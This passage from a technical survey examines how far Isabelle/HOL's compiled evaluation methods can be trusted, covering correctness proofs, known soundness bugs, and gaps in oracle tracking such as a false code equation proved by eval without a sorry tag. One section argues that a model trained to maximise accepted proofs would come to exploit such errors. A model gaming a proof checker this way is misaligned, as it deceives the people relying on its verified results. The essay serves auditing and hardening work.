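Haftmann and Nipkow prove one step of the translation correct, the one that replaces type classes with dictionaries. In Isabelle, the type of a term can decide which equation applies to it. The constant zero may equal 0 for natural numbers and the empty set for sets, for instance. SML chooses between equations by looking at the values of arguments, and zero has no arguments. So the generator collects the operations of each type in a dictionary and passes the dictionary around. The function sum, which adds up a list, changes like this:

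```
with type classes:    sum []   = zero
with dictionaries:    sum d [] = zero d
```

For natural numbers, d is a record containing addition and 0, and the new function zero takes the second entry out of it.

The two versions do not match step for step. With type classes, the program gets from zero to 0 in one step, but with dictionaries it takes two, one to build the record and one to take 0 out. The proof deals with this by assuming lazy evaluation, in which a program computes an argument only when it needs it. Haftmann and Nipkow show that each step that builds a record is then immediately followed by the step that takes something out. They merge each such pair into a single step, so that the two versions match one to one, and complete the proof by induction on the number of steps. SML is not lazy, but whenever it reaches a final value, lazy evaluation does too.

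Let E be the program's equations, t a well-typed term, and E_Δ and t_Δ the same equations and term after the translation. The theorem says that

```
E ⊢ t →* r    if and only if    E_Δ ⊢ t_Δ →* r
```

where →* stands for any number of rewriting steps, and r is a finished value made only of datatype constructors. Trust in eval needs only the direction from right to left, that the original equations also give any result the translated program gives. The value Holds, which is the only answer eval accepts, is a finished value in this sense.

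The theorem assumes that no two equations for a function apply to the same arguments. Real programs break this rule, including one that Haftmann prints, which defines "and" with the clauses conj p True = p and conj True p = p. Both clauses apply when both arguments are True. Haftmann and Nipkow believe that the theorem holds anyway, and I see little reason to worry here, since both clauses are theorems.

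Haftmann and Nipkow do not show that the translated program is well typed, but this omission is also harmless, because the SML compiler would reject an ill-typed program. They state that coherence holds, but say that a proof is beyond the scope of the paper. Coherence means that when Isabelle can build a dictionary for a type in several ways, all the results agree. If it failed, a program could use the wrong operation.

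The larger omission concerns the steps before and after the removal of type classes. Haftmann and Nipkow describe the translation into Mini-Haskell as straightforward and the final printing as "a mere syntactic adjustment", and prove nothing about either. But the printer can introduce errors if it misplaces parentheses, which depend on precedence numbers that users may supply, or if it gives a generated function a name that already means something in SML. The theorem is also about a mathematical description of the algorithm, and nobody has verified the ML code that implements it against that description.

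Haftmann and Nipkow note that this kind of proof is common practice and that the need for it varies between systems. The theorem prover ACL2 needs it less because its logic is almost a subset of the programming language Common Lisp, so the translation hardly changes anything.

### The machine-checked proof for normalization

Normalization starts from the same Mini-Haskell program, with type classes removed, so it depends on the same translation. It then compiles the program in its own way. *Normalization by Evaluation* (Aehlig and Nipkow, 2025) provides a stronger kind of evidence for this step by formalizing the method in Isabelle itself. The proof is in the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a refereed online collection of Isabelle developments.

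The main theorem is that if t and t′ are ordinary terms, and running the compiled form of t and reading the result back gives t′, then t →* t′. Here →* means rewriting with the program's rules and the usual rules for functions, all of which preserve equality. A second theorem is that t′ is in normal form, so no rule of the program applies to it.

To prove the first theorem, Aehlig and Nipkow assign to every intermediate state of the ML computation the term it represents. They then show that each ML step either leaves that term unchanged or rewrites it by a permitted rule. For example, storing an argument in a closure leaves the term unchanged, while running a compiled clause of fold rewrites it once. Their model of ML deliberately allows any matching clause to run, in any order of evaluation. The theorem therefore covers real ML, whose behavior is one of those the model allows.

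The model is simpler than the running code in several ways:

- **Types.** Terms in the model have no types, and its constants are bare integers. The theorem therefore has no bearing on how Isabelle restores the types of a result.
- **Rules.** The proof postulates an arbitrary set of rewrite rules with a few simple properties, such as that every variable on the right also occurs on the left. It applies to a real theory only if the code generator has produced the right rules.
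- **Repeated variables.** The model accepts rules such as x = x ≡ True directly, whereas the real code has to replace them using the test called same. Aehlig and colleagues acknowledge that one would still need to prove this replacement correct.
- **Dictionaries.** An early version of the source file by Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann, in *Tools/nbe.ML*, has a special form of value for unknown dictionaries, which the model lacks.

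These gaps affect ordinary goals. The proof of rev [a, b, c] = [c, b, a] from the previous section uses the test same, and if the elements have an arbitrary type, it also uses the oracle triv_of_class, which a model without types cannot describe. Aehlig and Nipkow first published the entry in February 2008, and the code has changed since then. Most visibly, it now attaches types to constants. Their proof is good evidence that the method is sound, but much weaker evidence that the current file contains no mistakes.

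### Adaptations

The correctness arguments so far concern programs that consist entirely of translated equations. Most programs that eval runs also contain hand-written SML. The example with member, for instance, uses SML's own lists, false and orelse.

Haftmann shows what happens without such pieces, using a function that tests whether a number lies in an interval. The generated SML program defines its own type of truth values and its own function for "and". That is correct but hard to read. It can also loop, because SML computes both arguments of an ordinary function before calling it, whereas its built-in andalso skips the second if the first is false. An adaptation fixes this. It is a declaration, made with the command code_printing, that contains lines such as

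```
constant HOL.conj ⇀ (SML) "_ andalso _"
```

From then on, Isabelle prints every "and" as andalso, with the two arguments in place of the underscores. Adaptations make programs more readable and faster, and also give them access to things that have no direct counterpart in higher-order logic, such as data structures they can modify in place.

Isabelle treats the text between the quotation marks as a string. It has no definition of andalso to compare with its definition of "and". If somebody typed orelse by mistake, Isabelle would accept the line, and eval could then prove True ∧ False. This is why Haftmann calls such declarations "completely axiomatic". An adaptation acts like an axiom that a piece of SML behaves like a certain constant, though this axiom is never stated as a formula.

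Haftmann advises users to avoid writing adaptations if at all possible. Users have to write them separately for each target language, no static check prevents them from producing garbage, and subtle errors can slip in unnoticed. Users can also add whole modules of target-language code, which Isabelle places in front of every program it generates for that language. They are responsible for keeping the printing rules, the added code and the list of reserved names consistent.

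#### What Isabelle/HOL loads

The standard library contains some adaptations, so nobody can avoid them entirely. The table lists the main ones that Haftmann describes or that appear in the SML programs he prints. Main is the theory that almost every Isabelle/HOL development imports.

| Theory | When it applies | Effect on SML programs |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Always | Truth values, lists, pairs and optional values become SML's own |
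| Code_Numeral | Part of Main | The type integer becomes SML's built-in integers |
| String | Part of Main | The type String.literal becomes SML strings |
| Code_Target_Int | On import | int uses integer |
| Code_Target_Nat | On import | nat uses integer |
| Code_Target_Bit_Shifts | On import | Bit shifts on integer use built-in operations |
| Code_Target_Numeral | On import | Combines the three theories above |
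| Code_Abstract_Char | On import | Characters become built-in integers |
| IArray | On import | The type iarray becomes SML arrays |

Printing True as true is easy to check by eye, and nearly every generated program tests it. Arithmetic and strings are riskier because they have more special cases. Higher-order logic defines division by zero to give 0, for example, while most programming languages raise an error. One revision of *HOL/Library/Code_Integer.thy*, an older Isabelle library file, therefore includes a test for a zero divisor in the Scala code it specifies for division. For Eval, the variant of SML that eval uses, it calls a division function from Isabelle's ML library. Strings are awkward because some languages build them from 8-bit units and others from Unicode characters. String.literal allows only the 128 ASCII characters, and the function that turns a string into character codes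 checks this while the program runs.

#### How natural numbers lost their adaptation

Isabelle's developers have reduced the unproved part over time, and natural numbers are the clearest case. By definition, a natural number is 0 or the successor of another, so a program that follows the definition needs a million constructors to store one million. An older library theory, *HOL/Library/Efficient_Nat.thy* (Berghofer and Haftmann), avoided this by translating the type nat directly to ML's integers, on the unproved assumption that the values would never be negative.

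In Isabelle, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, but ML's integer subtraction gives −1, which does not represent any natural number. The hand-written ML code therefore has to return 0 when the result is negative, and similar care is needed wherever a number could become negative. In a mailing-list exchange between Ridge and Lochbihler (2017), Lochbihler explained that a direct mapping from natural numbers to ML integers had been removed from Isabelle long before, because nobody had formally checked that all functions kept the values at 0 or above.

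The current design puts a layer of proof between nat and ML's integers. Haftmann's *HOL/Code_Numeral.thy* defines a new type, integer, as an exact copy of Isabelle's int, and only this copy has adaptations. His *Theory Code_Target_Nat* then represents each natural number by an integer and proves the equations that connect the two, including that turning a natural number into an integer and back gives the same number. Subtraction on nat now needs a code equation in terms of integer. That equation has to be a theorem, so an author who forgot the cut-off at 0 could not prove it. There is still no proof that ML's integers behave like the mathematical ones.

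### The same proof with a different trusted base

The trusted base of eval depends on what a theory imports, because adaptations come with theories. By default, Isabelle's program for int builds numbers from binary digits, using constructors from the logic and proved equations for addition and multiplication. If a theory loads the rational numbers but none of the numeral libraries, eval multiplies with those equations when it proves 42/12 = 7/2. Importing Code_Target_Numeral as well makes eval use Poly/ML's built-in integers for the multiplication, though the proof text stays the same. This is faster, but the result then also depends on the adaptations for integer and on Poly/ML's arithmetic.

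If theory A contains an adaptation for a constant, theory B imports A, and a user's theory imports B, then eval in the user's theory uses the adaptation whenever a program contains that constant, even if the user has never looked at A. Haftmann's warning that the soundness of eval "depends crucially on the correctness of the code generator setup" therefore applies to the setup of every theory in the import chain.

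The command code_reflect also changes later programs. It compiles generated functions once, and from then on programs for Eval call the compiled versions. The standard library uses code_reflect in the theory Predicate. So even the full text of a program that eval compiles may refer to functions whose code is elsewhere.

Imports affect normalization much less. It ignores adaptations, and the code equations a theory adds are theorems. A theory could still affect normalization by registering a class for triv_of_class.

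### Poly/ML and the word "kernel"

Eval uses some software that must already be trusted, because every Isabelle theorem depends on Poly/ML and its runtime system. Aehlig and colleagues chose to run normalization in the same process as Isabelle partly for this reason, and write that this adds nothing to the system software Isabelle needs.

That list of components is correct, but evaluation requires Poly/ML to compile more programs correctly. The kernel is one program that every user runs, and it changes slowly. Evaluation has Poly/ML compile a program that may never have existed before. One example is the function with very complicated patterns that slowed down normalization of the Flyspeck program. A compiler bug that affected only such patterns could produce a false theorem through normalization without affecting the kernel.

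Integer arithmetic is similar. Isabelle uses ML integers internally, for instance to number the bound variables in a term, so a serious fault in them would threaten every proof. But in an ordinary proof about a forty-digit number, the kernel works through the digits by rewriting, without multiplying forty-digit integers in ML. With the numeral libraries loaded, eval does multiply them in ML. A fault that appears only with very large numbers would therefore affect eval and probably nothing else.

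Paulson and colleagues write that the code generator "is part of the trusted kernel". This makes sense for theorems proved by eval and normalization, where a bug in the generator is as serious as a bug in the kernel. It also fits people who export a verified program and run it, since they rely on the translation even if they never use an oracle. But the generator is not part of the kernel in the usual sense, because it is outside the module that builds theorems, and its bugs do not affect proofs that use only simp and auto. Aehlig and colleagues are more exact in describing the part of normalization outside the logic as an extension of the trusted kernel.

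Haftmann's claim of a thin layer is compatible with this, and the history supports it. The first code generator compiled inductive predicates, which are relations defined by rules, directly into ML. The current one first turns them into recursive functions inside the logic and proves the two equivalent, which, as Paulson and colleagues put it, moved that work out of the kernel. Preprocessing and the new treatment of natural numbers use the same approach. But the thin layer consists only of the translation and the printer. Adaptations must also be trusted, and every imported theory can add more of them. For eval, the layer is therefore thin only in a theory whose imports add little to the standard adaptations, and checking this means reading the code_printing declarations.

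In the table below, "checked" means that the kernel derives the layer's result, "trusted" means that a mistake in the layer could let a false statement become a theorem, and a dash means that the method does not use the layer.

| Layer | code_simp | normalization | eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, axioms, and Poly/ML running Isabelle | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Code equations and preprocessing | Checked | Checked | Checked |
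| Translation to Mini-Haskell | Used, but a mistake cannot prove a false statement | Trusted; paper proof for type classes | Trusted; paper proof for type classes |
| Producing ML text | – | Trusted; machine-checked proof for a model without types | Trusted; no proof |
| Adaptations | – | – | Trusted; vary with the imported theories |
| Poly/ML compiling and running the new program | – | Trusted | Trusted |
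| Built-in integer arithmetic on the goal's numbers | – | – | Trusted if the program uses the type integer |
| Reading the result back and restoring types | – | Trusted | – |
| The oracle triv_of_class | – | Trusted for some goals with type variables | – |
| Rewriting the result into ordinary notation | Checked | Checked | Checked |

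## Have these methods ever accepted a false statement?

Yes, in February 2025 a user derived False in Isabelle with the method normalization. The same approach could in principle have proved anything. The fault was in a layer that only normalization uses, so it did not affect code_simp or eval. People have also found errors in hand-written code for the code generator and in Poly/ML's arithmetic, which eval relies on.

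### The normalization error of 2025

The error was in `same`, the test normalization uses to compare two values it cannot compute any further. The test may return false for equal values, but it must never return true for unequal ones. According to a change note in the 2021 version of `nbe.ML`, by Aehlig and colleagues, the name was chosen to "acknowledge underapproximation of equality".

In that version, the test could also return true for two unequal values when the terms contained a hidden type. In Isabelle/HOL, UNIV is the set of all values of some type, and card gives the number of elements of a finite set. If A and B are finite types of different sizes, card UNIV has a different value for each. Both terms normally print as card UNIV, and both have the type of natural numbers. They differ only in the type annotations that Isabelle keeps internally on card and UNIV.

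The 2021 program dropped those annotations. It represented a constant by an identifying number and a list of arguments. With names in place of the numbers, card UNIV became the same value for A as for B:

```
Const ("card", [Const ("UNIV", [])])
```

Suppose no code equation reduces this term for either type. The program then keeps both terms as finished values, and `same` treats them as identical. The equation `x = x ≡ True` applies, and the oracle asserts that A and B have the same number of elements. The kernel can prove that they do not, and the two theorems together give `False`.

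Normalization had two safeguards, but neither caught the error. The first rejected any result in which type inference had introduced new type variables. Here the error occurred earlier, during the run, and the result was True, which contains no type variables. The second was a side effect of type classes. An overloaded constant such as zero takes a dictionary of operations as an extra argument, and the dictionaries for two types differ, so same could distinguish the constants. But card and UNIV work the same way for every type and need no dictionary for A or B.

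The repair came on 4 April 2025, when Haftmann (2025), in *represent constants with explicit typargs to avoid false positives for equality approximations*, attached a list of types to every constant. The full title of the change gives a comparison of card UNIV with card UNIV as its example. The two values now look like this, again with names in place of numbers:

```
Const (("card", [A]), [Const (("UNIV", [A]), [])])
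Const (("card", [B]), [Const (("UNIV", [B]), [])])
```

In the July 2025 source by Aehlig and colleagues, the function `same` compares these types as well as the constants and their arguments. Two types match only if they have the same name and their arguments also match, and two type variables match only if they have the same name. Every compiled function also takes the types as an extra argument, as it already did with dictionaries, so that they are available wherever the program builds a constant.

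The absence of these types almost certainly caused the February error. The repair came about two months after the report, and its title mentions false positives in equality tests. Isabelle's NEWS file (2026) also attributes false positives in normalization to "incomplete handling of polymorphism in certain situations". Polymorphism here means that one constant, such as card, can be used at many types.

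The release notes list the correction under Isabelle2025-1, which came out in December 2025. Isabelle2025 had come out in March, after the error was reported but before it was fixed, so for about nine months the current release contained a soundness error that its developers knew about. The error was probably at least thirteen years old by the time it was fixed, because the 2012 paper on normalization already represents a constant by its name and arguments alone.

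In an older mailing-list exchange, Lochbihler had described a sign that normalization lost types. His example was a calculation with words, which are binary numbers of fixed width. Isabelle records this width in the word's type. After normalization, every occurrence of the function that makes a word from an integer had its own unknown width, and simp and many other methods could not work with the result. His terms immediately converted the words back to integers, whose type contains no width, so the width was hidden in the same way as the type in card UNIV. This was only a nuisance, since the result was too general to use, but it came from the same decision to run the program without types.

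The machine-checked proof by Aehlig and Nipkow did not prevent any of this, because their model has no types. The two versions of card UNIV are the same term in that model, so it is correct to call them equal. The error can arise only in a logic with types, so their theorem is still true.

The same comparison would have been harmless in the other two methods. code_simp applies x = x ≡ True through the kernel, which requires the two sides to agree in their types too. Eval never uses that equation, and it proves nothing if no other equation computes card UNIV.

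### Hand-written code and generated Haskell

The 2011 error concerned an older code generator. Alexander Krauss showed that its setup for well-founded recursion made Isabelle/HOL inconsistent.

Well-founded recursion is a general way to define functions that call themselves. The operator for it takes a relation R, which determines which arguments count as smaller, and a function body F. If R is well-founded, meaning that nobody can go on choosing smaller arguments forever, the resulting function f satisfies

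```
f x = F (f restricted to arguments smaller than x) x
```

If the body calls f on an argument that is not smaller than x, the restricted function returns a fixed but unknown value. The natural way to implement this operator in ML is to write f x = F f x and ignore R. This makes no difference if every recursive call is on a smaller argument. Otherwise, the program computes an ordinary result where the logic has an unknown value. Two such programs can return 0 and 1 where the logic has the same unknown value for both, and then 0 = 1 follows.

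The simpler equation f x = F f x is a theorem only if the recursive calls respect R, so nobody could have declared it as a code equation without first proving that they do. Hand-written target code requires no such proof. Isabelle has since dropped the older generator, but an adaptation for eval could still contain this kind of mistake.

The code generator can also target Haskell, and René Thiemann found a term that Isabelle can prove true but that evaluates to False in the generated Haskell program. This is a serious error for anyone who exports verified programs to Haskell, because the exported program does not do what was proved.

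A wrong result from generated Haskell code does not by itself give a false theorem, because no Isabelle proof method runs Haskell. Eval runs SML, so the printer, adaptations and compiler for Haskell are not involved. The two languages share the stages up to the intermediate language, however, and an error there could affect both. One can test for this by using eval to try to prove the correct result for the same term. If eval proves it, the shared stages have handled that term correctly and the fault is probably on the Haskell side. If eval proves the negation, the error is in something that eval also uses, and Isabelle is unsound.

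### A wrong bit shift in Poly/ML

In December 2025, shortly before the release of Isabelle2025-1, Matichuk reported an error in the software that eval uses. *Incorrect result from signed right-shift when using Code_Target_Numeral* (Matichuk, 2025) describes how a release candidate gave a wrong answer when it shifted a 32-bit word five places to the right.

The word was 0x80000010, which is −2,147,483,632 as a signed number. A right shift by five places divides by 32 and rounds down, so the exact quotient, −67,108,863.5, should become −67,108,864, or 0xFC000000. Isabelle displayed 0xFC000001, which is −67,108,863, so the built-in shift had in effect rounded toward zero.

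Isabelle evaluated the shift incorrectly only if the theory imported Code_Target_Numeral, which brings in Poly/ML's built-in integers. Matichuk traced the fault to a new version of Poly/ML. Isabelle's own code was correct, and the adaptation was reasonable, since it translated Isabelle's right shift into Poly/ML's.

Matichuk used the value command, which does not prove theorems. But eval compiles the same equations with the same adaptations, so it would very probably have accepted a theorem that the shifted word equals 0xFC000001. The kernel can prove that the shifted word equals 0xFC000000, so the two theorems together would have given another proof of False. Lean's native_decide has had a comparable error in string slicing.

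Makarius Wenzel called the report very relevant for the release and considered going back to the previous version of Poly/ML. Peter Lammich wrote that if the faulty version made it into the release, the developers would have to disable any code generator setup that could make eval malfunction. Wenzel replied that the final release would not include the faulty version. By the end of 6 December, less than two days after the report, he had switched the release branch to a corrected Poly/ML.

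Existing tests had missed the error, although a development in the Archive of Formal Proofs tests code generation for words extensively. Haftmann explained in the same thread that Matichuk's example uses Isabelle's general word type rather than the target language's own word types. The general type runs on integers, and the integer shift was at fault. Isabelle's test suite now checks this case explicitly.

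Isabelle2025-1 also increased the use of such operations. According to Isabelle's NEWS file, the theory that maps bit shifts to target-language operations is now part of Main, which nearly every development imports. With the library Code_Target_Nat, bit operations on natural numbers now also run on built-in integers. These changes make programs faster, but they also make more eval proofs depend on this part of Poly/ML.

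### One error a decade

In January 2026, Paulson wrote on his blog that Isabelle has had about one soundness error a decade. His count includes two errors in overloading, from 2005 and 2015.

Overloading lets a constant have separate definitions at different types, which is safe only if the definitions are not circular. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a pair of circular definitions that Isabelle did not detect because the circularity passed through a type. The size of the type depended on the value of a constant, and the constant's definition depended on the size of the type. The two definitions could be chosen so that they contradicted each other.

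Kubota quotes Nipkow, one of Isabelle's developers, as writing that the problem "concerns and endangers the very core of what we are doing". Popescu later reported that Isabelle2016 requires users to declare overloading more explicitly and rejects the circular example.

An overloading error is worse than any of the evaluation errors in that it affects every proof method. Once Isabelle has accepted contradictory definitions, the kernel can derive False from them by correct steps, so using code_simp offers no protection.

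| Error | code_simp and ordinary proofs | normalization | eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading (2005, 2015) | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Well-founded recursion (2011) | Not affected | Not affected | Older code generator only |
| Hidden types (repaired 2025) | Not affected | Affected | Not affected |
| Bit shift (release candidate, 2025) | Not affected | Not affected | Very probably affected |

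These numbers are small and include only errors that somebody found and reported. Still, compiled evaluation accounts for about as many entries as the rest of Isabelle, although it is a small part of the system. Paulson's rate of one error a decade is therefore a reasonable guide for proofs that use only simp, auto and similar methods. The rate should be higher for a proof that uses normalization or eval, because errors in the compiled methods can affect it as well as the errors that can affect any proof.

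### Accident and search

Paulson thinks a user is unlikely to run into such an error by accident. He had made a related point ten years earlier, in a message that Carneiro (2016) quotes in *Talk on Formal Verification*. As far as Paulson knew, nobody had published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. He acknowledged that people had reported errors in various systems, but found it encouraging that the users themselves had generally recognized them.

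The known cases mostly support him. Nobody formalizing ordinary mathematics defines a type in terms of a constant and that same constant in terms of the type. The normalization error could occur only when someone compared two terms that no equation could reduce and that differed only in a hidden type.

The bit shift is different because software verification routinely involves shifting negative numbers. Here the protection was that people usually try to prove what they believe. A user who expects 0xFC000000 states that as the goal, and the faulty program makes eval fail. The user then investigates why a true statement can't be proved. In honest use, an evaluation error is therefore more likely to block a true theorem than to let a false one through.

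This protection is weaker when nobody knows the answer in advance. Suppose a program checks a hundred thousand cases and returns a single truth value. If an error turns false into true in one of those cases, the user sees the result they hoped for and has no reason to look further. People need eval for large checks of this kind, so even among honest users, Paulson's argument is less reassuring for eval than for ordinary proofs.

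The more basic objection is that all this experience comes from people who wanted their theorems to be true. In a mailing-list thread with Makarius about the overloading paper, Tjark Weber wrote that Isabelle and other proof assistants evolved in a setting where "users typically act in good faith". He added that few people outside a small community understand that an Isabelle theory is not itself a machine-checked proof.

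A program that searches for accepted proofs has no such intentions. Suppose, for illustration, that one proof attempt in a million hits a soundness error. A person who makes ten thousand attempts in a career will probably never see it, while a model that makes a hundred million attempts in training will hit it about a hundred times. If the harness rewards every accepted proof, training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked, even if the model does not understand the error. The protection that comes from stating true goals also disappears, because the program loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and can try another.

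The Collatz "disproof" that Lean accepted in July 2026 is the best evidence so far that this concern is practical. It contained no sorry and relied on a kernel error in the handling of nested inductive types, which are data types defined in terms of structures that contain them. Three days after its publication, Kiran Gopinathan had reduced it to a short proof of False, according to the account that skybrian excerpts. This is one case in another proof assistant, and people were involved throughout, but it undermines the inference that nobody will find an error because nobody has stumbled on it yet. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* agreed that proof assistants need a lot of work before they suit reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts.

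Paulson's count seems acceptable as a description of the past, but not as a forecast for automated search. It measures how often people noticed an error, which depends on how hard they looked as well as on how many errors there were. Normalization had its flaw for a decade or more without anyone reporting a false theorem. That is reassuring about the theorems people proved in those years, but it also means that a long period without reports is weak evidence that the current code is correct.

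The tool that checks whole developments, isabelle build, normally rejects the command sorry, but in Isabelle2025-1 it accepted it. A new default setting made Isabelle treat the commands in a build as interactive, and sorry is legal in interactive use. Isabelle's NEWS file lists the correction under Isabelle2025-2, released in January 2026. The bug hardly mattered to honest authors, because they know where they have written sorry. But a harness that used Isabelle2025-1 with its default settings and checked only whether the build succeeded would have accepted sorry as a proof of any statement. Those theorems still carried the oracle tag for sorry, so a harness that also ran thm_oracles would have caught them.

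## Which published proofs rely on evaluation, and does Isabelle record it?

Compiled evaluation matters most for proofs that contain a large finite computation. When Aehlig and colleagues timed the Ackermann function, the simplifier took more than 600 times as long as eval. At that ratio, a check that takes eval one hour would take code_simp 25 days, if it had enough memory.

The best-known example is part of Flyspeck. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. In Hales's proof, any counterexample would produce a planar graph with certain numerical properties, which he calls tame. A program lists all the tame graphs, and further calculations rule them out. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow wrote the enumeration as functions in Isabelle/HOL and proved, with ordinary kernel proofs, that it misses no tame graph. The remaining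 ground goal was that every graph the program produces matches one in a stored archive. Eval proves it by running the program.

Nipkow explained on the Isabelle mailing list that the archive consisted of five lists with 20,000 graphs in total, which Isabelle could not handle as ordinary definitions. He therefore put the lists into ML files, which Poly/ML could read, and turned them into Isabelle definitions with the ML function Code_Runtime.polyml_as_definition. This worked because the lists contain only integers and other lists, which exist in both languages. Anyone who reads the final theorem as a statement about the graphs in those files relies on this conversion as well as on eval.

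Fabian Immler's work on the Lorenz attractor has a similar structure. Solutions of a simple model of convection approach this butterfly-shaped set. Warwick Tucker's proof that the attractor exists needs rigorous numerical bounds on many solutions, which Tucker computed with a C++ program. Immler wrote his own program, proved in Isabelle that it computes correct bounds, and ran it as compiled code to certify Tucker's computations.

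In both projects, the kernel checked the algorithm's correctness proof, and only the result of running the program depends on the code generator and the compiler. This is a large improvement on the programs in the original proofs, where readers had to trust the algorithm too.

Some users rely on evaluation without calling eval directly. The method approximation proves inequalities between real expressions, such as bounds on a sine or a logarithm, by computing with intervals. Like eval, it runs compiled code and uses an oracle to accept the result as a theorem.

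A library can offer proof by evaluation as an option. In *Complex Bounded Operators in Isabelle/HOL*, Unruh and Rodríguez Caballero (2026) describe an 18,758-line library about operators on complex vector spaces, built mainly for reasoning about quantum programs. Many of these spaces are infinite-dimensional, so their operators can't be written as finite matrices. For the finite-dimensional ones, one theory connects operators to matrices, and another, of 550 lines, sets up code generation. Users can then prove facts about particular operators by computation, under "the additional assumption that Isabelle's code generation is sound". Only proofs that use this feature need the assumption, so two theorems from the same library can have different trusted bases, and readers need a record for each theorem to tell which ones rely on code generation.

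### What thm_oracles prints

Isabelle keeps such a record by storing, with each theorem, the oracles that its own proof called and references to the theorems that the proof used. The command thm_oracles, added in August 2019, searches these references. According to the manual text in Isabelle's *added command 'thm_oracles'* (2019), it covers "the full graph of transitive dependencies".

Berghofer and Makarius (2019) implement the search in about ten lines of *Pure/Thy/thm_deps.ML*. The function collects the oracles of the given theorem, moves on to every theorem used in its proof, and continues until nothing new remains. It keeps a table of visited theorems so that it processes each only once. Isabelle checks proofs in parallel, so the function also waits for proofs that are still running.

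A short theory file shows how this applies to the three methods:

```
lemma a: "(42 / 12 :: rat) = 7 / 2"  by eval
lemma b: "(42 / 12 :: rat) = 7 / 2"  by normalization
lemma c: "(42 / 12 :: rat) = 7 / 2"  by code_simp

thm_oracles a
thm_oracles b
thm_oracles c
```

The next table gives the oracles for these lemmas and two other cases, leaving out any theory name that Isabelle puts in front.

| Theorem | Oracles |
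|---|---|
| 42/12 = 7/2 by eval | holds_by_evaluation |
| 42/12 = 7/2 by normalization | normalization_by_evaluation |
| 42/12 = 7/2 by code_simp | None |
| rev [a, b, c] = [c, b, a] by normalization, elements of arbitrary type | normalization_by_evaluation, triv_of_class |
| Any statement by sorry | skip_proof |

Later theorems inherit these tags, so the command is more reliable than searching a project's text for "eval". A text search misses approximation and any user-defined proof method that has another name but calls eval internally.

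The record can also include the proposition that the oracle asserted. According to Isabelle's manual for ML programmers, this happens only if the setting Proofterm.proofs was at least 1 when the oracle ran. For eval, the proposition shows exactly which computation the theorem depends on, so a reader who doubts a long proof could try to recheck just that computation by other means.

Programs can get the same information from the ML function Thm_Deps.all_oracles, which takes a list of theorems and returns their oracles. To allow only certain oracles, a project can pass its theorems to this function at the end of a build and raise an exception if it returns any oracle whose name is not on a list of allowed ones.

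The names in such a list are easy to get wrong. In an early version of normalization, Isabelle's *Pure/nbe.ML*, the oracle is called Pure.normalization, so a list written for that version would not include the current name. Eval's oracle has kept its name longer and is already called holds_by_evaluation in an older version of Isabelle's *code_runtime.ML*. For sorry, the official announcement of thm_oracles gives the name Pure.skip_proofs, but the source code from the same month uses skip_proof, without the final s, so a check that forbade only the announced name would never find a sorry.

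### What the tag for eval leaves out

Isabelle records the same tag, holds_by_evaluation, for every theorem proved by eval. The tag does not show which adaptations the program used or whether it multiplied with Poly/ML's integers, so an eval proof that imports no numeral library looks the same in the record as one that relies on a user's hand-written SML.

A less obvious gap concerns the code equations. Suppose somebody writes

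```
definition f :: "nat ⇒ bool" where "f n = False"

lemma [code]: "f n = True"  sorry

lemma wrong: "f 0"  by eval
```

The false equation in the middle replaces the definition as the program for `f`. `eval` compiles it, gets `Holds`, and proves a false theorem. The oracle's ML function returns only a proposition, with no reference to the theorems from which Isabelle generated the program. The record for `wrong` should therefore contain `holds_by_evaluation` but not `skip_proof`, the tag for `sorry`. If the last line used `code_simp` instead, the kernel would rewrite with the false equation, and `skip_proof` would appear in the record.

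Anyone who accepts holds_by_evaluation has already agreed to trust its result, so this is not a flaw by eval's own standards. But a project that permits eval and forbids sorry can't check only the final theorem. It also has to keep sorry out of the proofs of its code equations, most simply by having the build reject sorry everywhere.

### What a successful build reveals

A build checks that every proof in a development succeeds. It accepts a proof by eval or normalization like any other, so it finishes without a warning and its result does not show that the theorems depend on compiled code.

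According to Isabelle's reference manual, sorry works only in interactive use or when the option quick_and_dirty is on. Apart from the bug in Isabelle2025-1, a successful build with that option off therefore means that no proof used sorry in the normal way. Isabelle has no corresponding option that makes a build reject eval.

The quick_and_dirty option can also confuse an audit because, to save time, it makes Isabelle skip some of the internal proofs it normally carries out when a user defines a datatype or a function. In one case on a user forum, somebody defined a function that always returns 0 and proved with auto that its values at 5 and 7 are equal. The theorem carried the tag for sorry when the project was built with quick_and_dirty, but not in an interactive session, even though the user had not written sorry anywhere. An audit should therefore run with the option off, or it will report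 skipped proofs that have nothing to do with the author's own work.

### Tags that disappeared in type classes

For many years the record had a serious hole. In December 2015, Nemouchi, Feliachi and colleagues (2015), in *Isabelle in Certification Processes*, warned that oracle tags get lost "on the level of type expressions". In 2017 users on the Isabelle mailing list demonstrated the problem with type classes. Kubota posted a file that contains both their example and an extension of his own. Shortened and with new names, the example is

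```
lemma bad: "1 + 1 = 3"  sorry

class odd_sum = semiring_1 +
  assumes law: "1 + 1 = 3"

instance nat :: odd_sum
  by standard (rule bad)

lemmas bad' = law [where ?'a = nat]
```

The class odd_sum consists of number-like types in which 1 + 1 = 3. Defining it is harmless, because a class need not have any useful members. The instance command then declares that the natural numbers belong to the class, using the unproved lemma to justify this. The last line applies the class's law to the natural numbers.

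Both bad and bad' state that 1 + 1 = 3, and both depend on sorry. The file includes its own checking command in ML, because thm_oracles did not exist yet, and this command found the tag on bad but not on bad'. The proof of bad' applies the class law to the natural numbers, which requires them to belong to the class. The kernel treated their membership as an established fact about the type and did not record its proof. Kubota's extension used a contradictory class law in the same way and derived False with no visible dependency on sorry.

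Kubota acknowledged that the word sorry still had to appear somewhere in the file, so a build without quick_and_dirty would have rejected it. But the gap also affected compiled evaluation, which such a build would accept. Suppose an author defines a type with 50 elements and a multiplication table, and wants to show that the type belongs to the class of semigroups. The author could use eval to check that multiplication is associative in all 50³ = 125,000 cases. Every theorem about semigroups would then apply to the new type, and before the repair none of the resulting theorems would have had to carry the oracle tag.

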